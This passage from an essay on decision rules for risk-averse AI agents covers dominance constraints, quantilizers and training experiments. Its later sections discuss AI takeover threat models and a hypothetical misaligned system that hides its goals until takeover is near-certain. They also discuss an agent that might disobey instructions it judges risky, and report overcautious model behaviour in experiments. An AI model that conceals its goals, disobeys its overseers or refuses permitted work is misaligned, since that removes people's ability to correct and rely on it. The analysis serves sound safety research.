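The constraint limits how much the investor stakes, but it doesn't reduce the investor's appetite for tiny chances of huge payoffs. As N grows, the implied utility function gets steeper below 2, by just enough to keep the investor at w = 1/2. Above 2 it is still linear and unbounded. An investor who kept the old multiplier of 1.5 and was then offered the asset that can pay 1,002 would put everything in it.

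The small risk has an expected shortfall below 1 of only 0.00001, but the constraint rules it out because the benchmark has no shortfall. Raising the payoff from 2 to 2 billion makes no difference. If every alternative to the benchmark carries some such risk, as walking to the shops does, the agent can only choose the benchmark.

The agent is thus timid about anything below the benchmark's worst outcome and fanatical about anything above it. Each repair below addresses one of these faults, and some make the other worse.

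### A riskier benchmark or a tolerance

Suppose the benchmark pays 0.9 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Its expected shortfall below 1 is 0.001, a hundred times that of the small risk, and it also has a positive expected shortfall below levels between 0.9 and 1. The constraint now allows the small risk, even if it requires first-order dominance.

This only lowers the threshold to 0.9. An option that pays 2 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying 0.89 still fails, because the benchmark never pays less than 0.9. To avoid inaction entirely, the benchmark has to include every bad outcome that the agent may need to risk. A reference policy taken from real behaviour probably comes close to including them all, because people who walk to the shops already risk a car accident. But the probabilities of its worst outcomes are the hardest to estimate from samples.

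An agent can also replace the benchmark's risk with a different one. Suppose the benchmark pays −999 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise 1, so its expected shortfall below 1 is 0.1. If the agent finds a way to get 1 for certain, it can stake 0.1 of that on a long shot and still satisfy the second-order constraint. Making its other choices safer therefore leads the agent to gamble more.

A tolerance of 0.001 on every shortfall also allows both the small risk and long shots. An agent with a sure payoff of 1 can stake 0.001 on a long shot, and a mean-maximizer always will. The tolerance also permits a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. If the test applies to each decision separately, an agent that accepts this risk in 1,000 decisions has a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 at least once.

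### A cap on the payoffs that count

The agent can instead maximize the mean of a capped payoff, where anything above 10 counts as 10, still subject to dominating a certain 1. With the one-in-a-billion ticket, it then stakes only about 4 billionths, which is enough to reach 10 if it wins. A larger stake would lose more if the ticket loses, and a win would still count as 10.

Suppose payoffs above 6 count as 6 in the investor's problem. This changes nothing when the risky asset's best payoff is 6. When the asset's best payoff is 1,002, the portfolio's best payoff reaches 6 at w = 0.004. Raising w further lowers the average capped payoff by 1/3 per unit of w, so the investor chooses w = 0.004. The cap alone prevents the gambling, and the dominance constraint no longer binds.

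This agent is not fanatical, but it is timid near the cap. It prefers a sure 10 to a 99.9% chance of 10 billion. Someone also has to choose the level above which further gains stop counting. A smooth bounded utility function avoids a sharp cut-off, but the same trade-off between fanaticism and timidity remains. The cap does not prevent paralysis, because the constraint still rejects the small risk.

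### Background risk

Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proved in *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise* (2020) that if one gamble has a higher mean than another, adding some independent random amount to both makes the first dominate the second in the first order. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) builds a general theory of rational choice on results of this kind. Whatever an agent does, it is usually very uncertain about the total value of what will happen. With enough of this background uncertainty, the option with the higher mean becomes dominant, so an agent that only rejects dominated options still chooses well in ordinary cases. Tarsney also shows that an option becomes dominant less easily if its advantage depends on smaller probabilities of more extreme payoffs.

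A dominance constraint can use the same idea by comparing totals, with the same independent background added to the option and to the benchmark. How much this changes depends on the background. Suppose it has a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, and differs from its mean by b on average. Take an option X that is worse than the benchmark Y at the bottom but has a higher mean, with expected-shortfall curves that cross once. The second-order constraint then reduces to one inequality:

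E[exp(−X/b)] ≤ E[exp(−Y/b)].

The condition comes from the lowest thresholds, and if the constraint holds there, it holds at all the others. The same condition determines whether an agent with an exponential utility function likes X at least as much as Y.

The small risk passes for every b above about 0.0015, so a very small background is enough to prevent inaction. The long shot passes only if p is at least 1 − exp(−1/b), or about 1/b when b is large. With b = 100, the constraint never allows giving up a sure 1 for a chance below about 1%, however large the payoff.

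This is the best of the repairs for ordinary risks, but it has costs:

- It doesn't protect the surplus. Adding independent noise never destroys dominance, so the agent may still stake 0.2 on any long shot.
- A larger background permits longer shots. If the agent counts everything uncertain in the world and b is a million, a one-in-a-million chance can justify giving up the sure 1.
- The result depends on the background's tail. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the small risk fails the test, but only at thresholds about 690 standard deviations below the mean. Dropping such thresholds solves this, but only by ignoring part of the constraint.
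- What the agent may do depends on how uncertain it is about things it can't affect. Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt is aimed at rankings of this kind.

The table compares the rules when the ticket wins one time in a billion and pays 2 billion times the stake.

| Rule | Long shot instead of a sure 1 | Stake when 1.2 is secure | Small risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean, no constraint | Accepts if pN is above 1 | 1.2 | Accepts |
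| Must dominate a sure 1 | Rejects | 0.2 | Rejects |
| Benchmark pays 0.9 one time in a hundred | Rejects | 0.201 | Accepts |
| Tolerance of 0.001 | Rejects if p is below 0.999 | 0.201 | Accepts |
| Payoffs count only up to 10 | Rejects | Almost nothing | Rejects |
| Background with b = 100 | Rejects if p is below about 1% | About 0.2 | Accepts |

No single repair gives a sensible answer in every column, but combining a cap with either the background or the riskier benchmark does. An agent with either combination is still timid near the cap, and Beckstead and Thomas's theorem implies that it must have some fault of this kind.

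### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a different remedy that limits the agent's choice of actions instead of its outcomes. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as what a person might do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and randomly picks one from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the reference chooses evenly among 1,000 actions and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks one of the best ten. A maximizer would always take a long shot with an enormous expected payoff, but the quantilizer would take it only one time in ten.

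No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The same therefore holds for every outcome, so that

P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t)/q for every threshold t,

where X is the quantilizer's outcome and Y the reference's. This is the first-order constraint with a tolerance that multiplies. A disaster that never happens under the reference remains impossible, unlike under an added tolerance. But if the reference has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% can have a chance of up to 1 in 100.

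A quantilizer's guarantee holds even if the agent's estimates of outcomes are wrong, while a dominance test that relies on those estimates fails when the agent underestimates a rare loss. Quantilizers also never leave the agent without an allowed action, since some action is always in the top fraction. However, they perform worse. If a person would come up with a good plan once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses it with probability at most 1 in 10 million, whereas a dominance constraint would allow the agent to follow it every time.

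### What training on samples can teach

The three cases assume that the agent applies the constraint to the probabilities it believes. Training usually applies it to sampled outcomes instead, and the lessons can be quite different.

A payoff with probability 1 in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million episodes. If it never appears, every ticket the agent buys is a loss, so training for the mean alone already teaches the agent not to buy. If the payoff did appear, it would outweigh all the other rewards, which is one reason designers clip or rescale rewards. The agent then learns from rewards within a limited range, and its training doesn't determine how it would value a payoff a billion times larger.

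Whether the constraint leads to inaction here also depends on which outcomes happen to be sampled. With 1,000 episodes, the unlikely payoff of 0.99 appears in about 63% of samples, and the constraint rejects the option. In the other 37%, the option seems to pay 2 for certain, so the constraint allows it.

A policy that satisfies the constraint in training may not have learned a general attitude to risk. The cliff-walking agents in the last section learned a safe route through a grid. If such an agent could also read, its training would not determine how it responds to a written offer of a one-in-a-billion chance at a huge payoff. The multiplier is adjusted during training until the constraint holds, but afterwards the policy has only the behavior it learned.

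An agent that understands language can be trained on described gambles, with the probabilities stated in the question. The designer can then reward the right choice directly, without the rare event ever having to occur. Recent work on risk-averse agents takes this approach, although its target is a utility function rather than a dominance constraint.

### Proposals and experiments with risk-averse agents

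Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They want to make it possible to pay a system with bad goals to cooperate, since a system that maximizes its expected resources would attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success unless someone offered it more than half the universe. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

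u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α might be 0.01. This is an exponential utility, and its upper bound is 1. An agent with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of any fortune whatever. Tiny chances appeal to it even less. A sure dollar has a utility of about 0.00995, so no payoff with a probability below 0.995% can compete with it. The Laplace background gives the same limit when b is $100, because the two conditions are identical.

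The function has no lower bound, so this agent is fanatical about losses in Russell's sense. In an example from Forethought, the agent gives up a near-certainty of unlimited gains to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of an outcome worth −2,000. That outcome has a utility of about −485 million, so even at this probability it lowers expected utility by about 4.9, while the possible gains together add less than 1.

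Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such an agent might disobey an instruction that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Paying the agent helps, because it can use the money to soften the catastrophe. If it thinks it has a better than 50% chance of softening the catastrophe, it will follow instructions that double the risk, and if it thinks the chance is above 90%, it will accept a tenfold increase. If the baseline risk is very low, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the agent would then need a chance above 99.9% to comply. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximizing human welfare.

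Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on astronomically high stakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, chose the safe option in 2% of the high-stakes questions. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adding a risk-averse direction to the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. The risk aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

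Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote short descriptions of the character, including the trait of being "risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to answer as if the description were always in front of them. The training prompts contained no menus of options with numerical probabilities. On tests that changed the form of the question in four ways, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. On the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better.

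The same study tested for excessive caution. One test offers a larger chance of a smaller payoff, which only an overly risk-averse agent would take. Another uses gambles close to the point where the target agent is indifferent. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in the second test. Character training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

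No published experiment seems to have tested fanaticism directly. The benchmark varies the size of the prizes enormously, but a sample question from Dhoot and colleagues offers an 86% chance of $28,000 or a 78% chance of $890,000, each with a $70,000 loss otherwise. Choosing the safer option gives up about $665,000 of expected value, which shows strong risk aversion at ordinary odds but not what the model would do with a one-in-a-billion chance. A direct test could offer a sure dollar against a chance p of $10/p and lower p from one in ten to one in a billion. The mean stays at $10, so a model that maximizes it would accept the gamble at every step. The opposite test, for paralysis, would offer a large, near-certain gain with a smaller and smaller chance of a modest loss.

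### Whether the caution would carry over

Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons to expect training to work. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is easy to reward accurately because an agent with exponential utility makes the same choices whatever its other wealth or independent background risk. Training also doesn't have to produce one exact utility function, since a system with any goal could be safe to bargain with if it prefers a likely modest payment to a less likely takeover. They also think a system may learn such a simple preference before it is capable enough to fake it.

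Critics doubt that an AI that is cautious about small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real chance of taking over. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter calls this probably the most important disagreement. Another argues that an AI reasons in long chains of uncertain steps and may be cautious about steps nobody foresaw. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the paper objects that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system chosen preferences, and that anyone who did could simply give it good goals. The authors reply that a failsafe is worth having even if it works only some of the time and only covers systems that are not yet sure a takeover would succeed.

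A critic on LessWrong worries that a system with bad goals might become so cautious that it does nothing, not even accept payment to reveal those goals, until it can attempt a takeover that is nearly certain to succeed. The critic sees some value in systems that try early and fail, because a failed attempt would be convincing evidence of danger. Thornley replies that counting on such attempts means accepting a real chance that one succeeds, and that a cautious system would do useful work for small payments in the meantime.

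Other critics say that useful work, such as research on making AI safe, requires taking risks. The proposal addresses this by distinguishing the system's own resources from those it manages. Hedge-fund traders are risk-averse about their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take risks with the fund's. Similarly, a dominance constraint on a system's own payments would still let it take risks in its work, whereas a constraint on the results of that work would restrict those risks.

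*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompting did not remove the effect. This caution was a side effect of training for other goals, so a designer who adds a dominance constraint should measure how cautious the model already is. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose caution users can adjust without retraining by changing its CVaR level.
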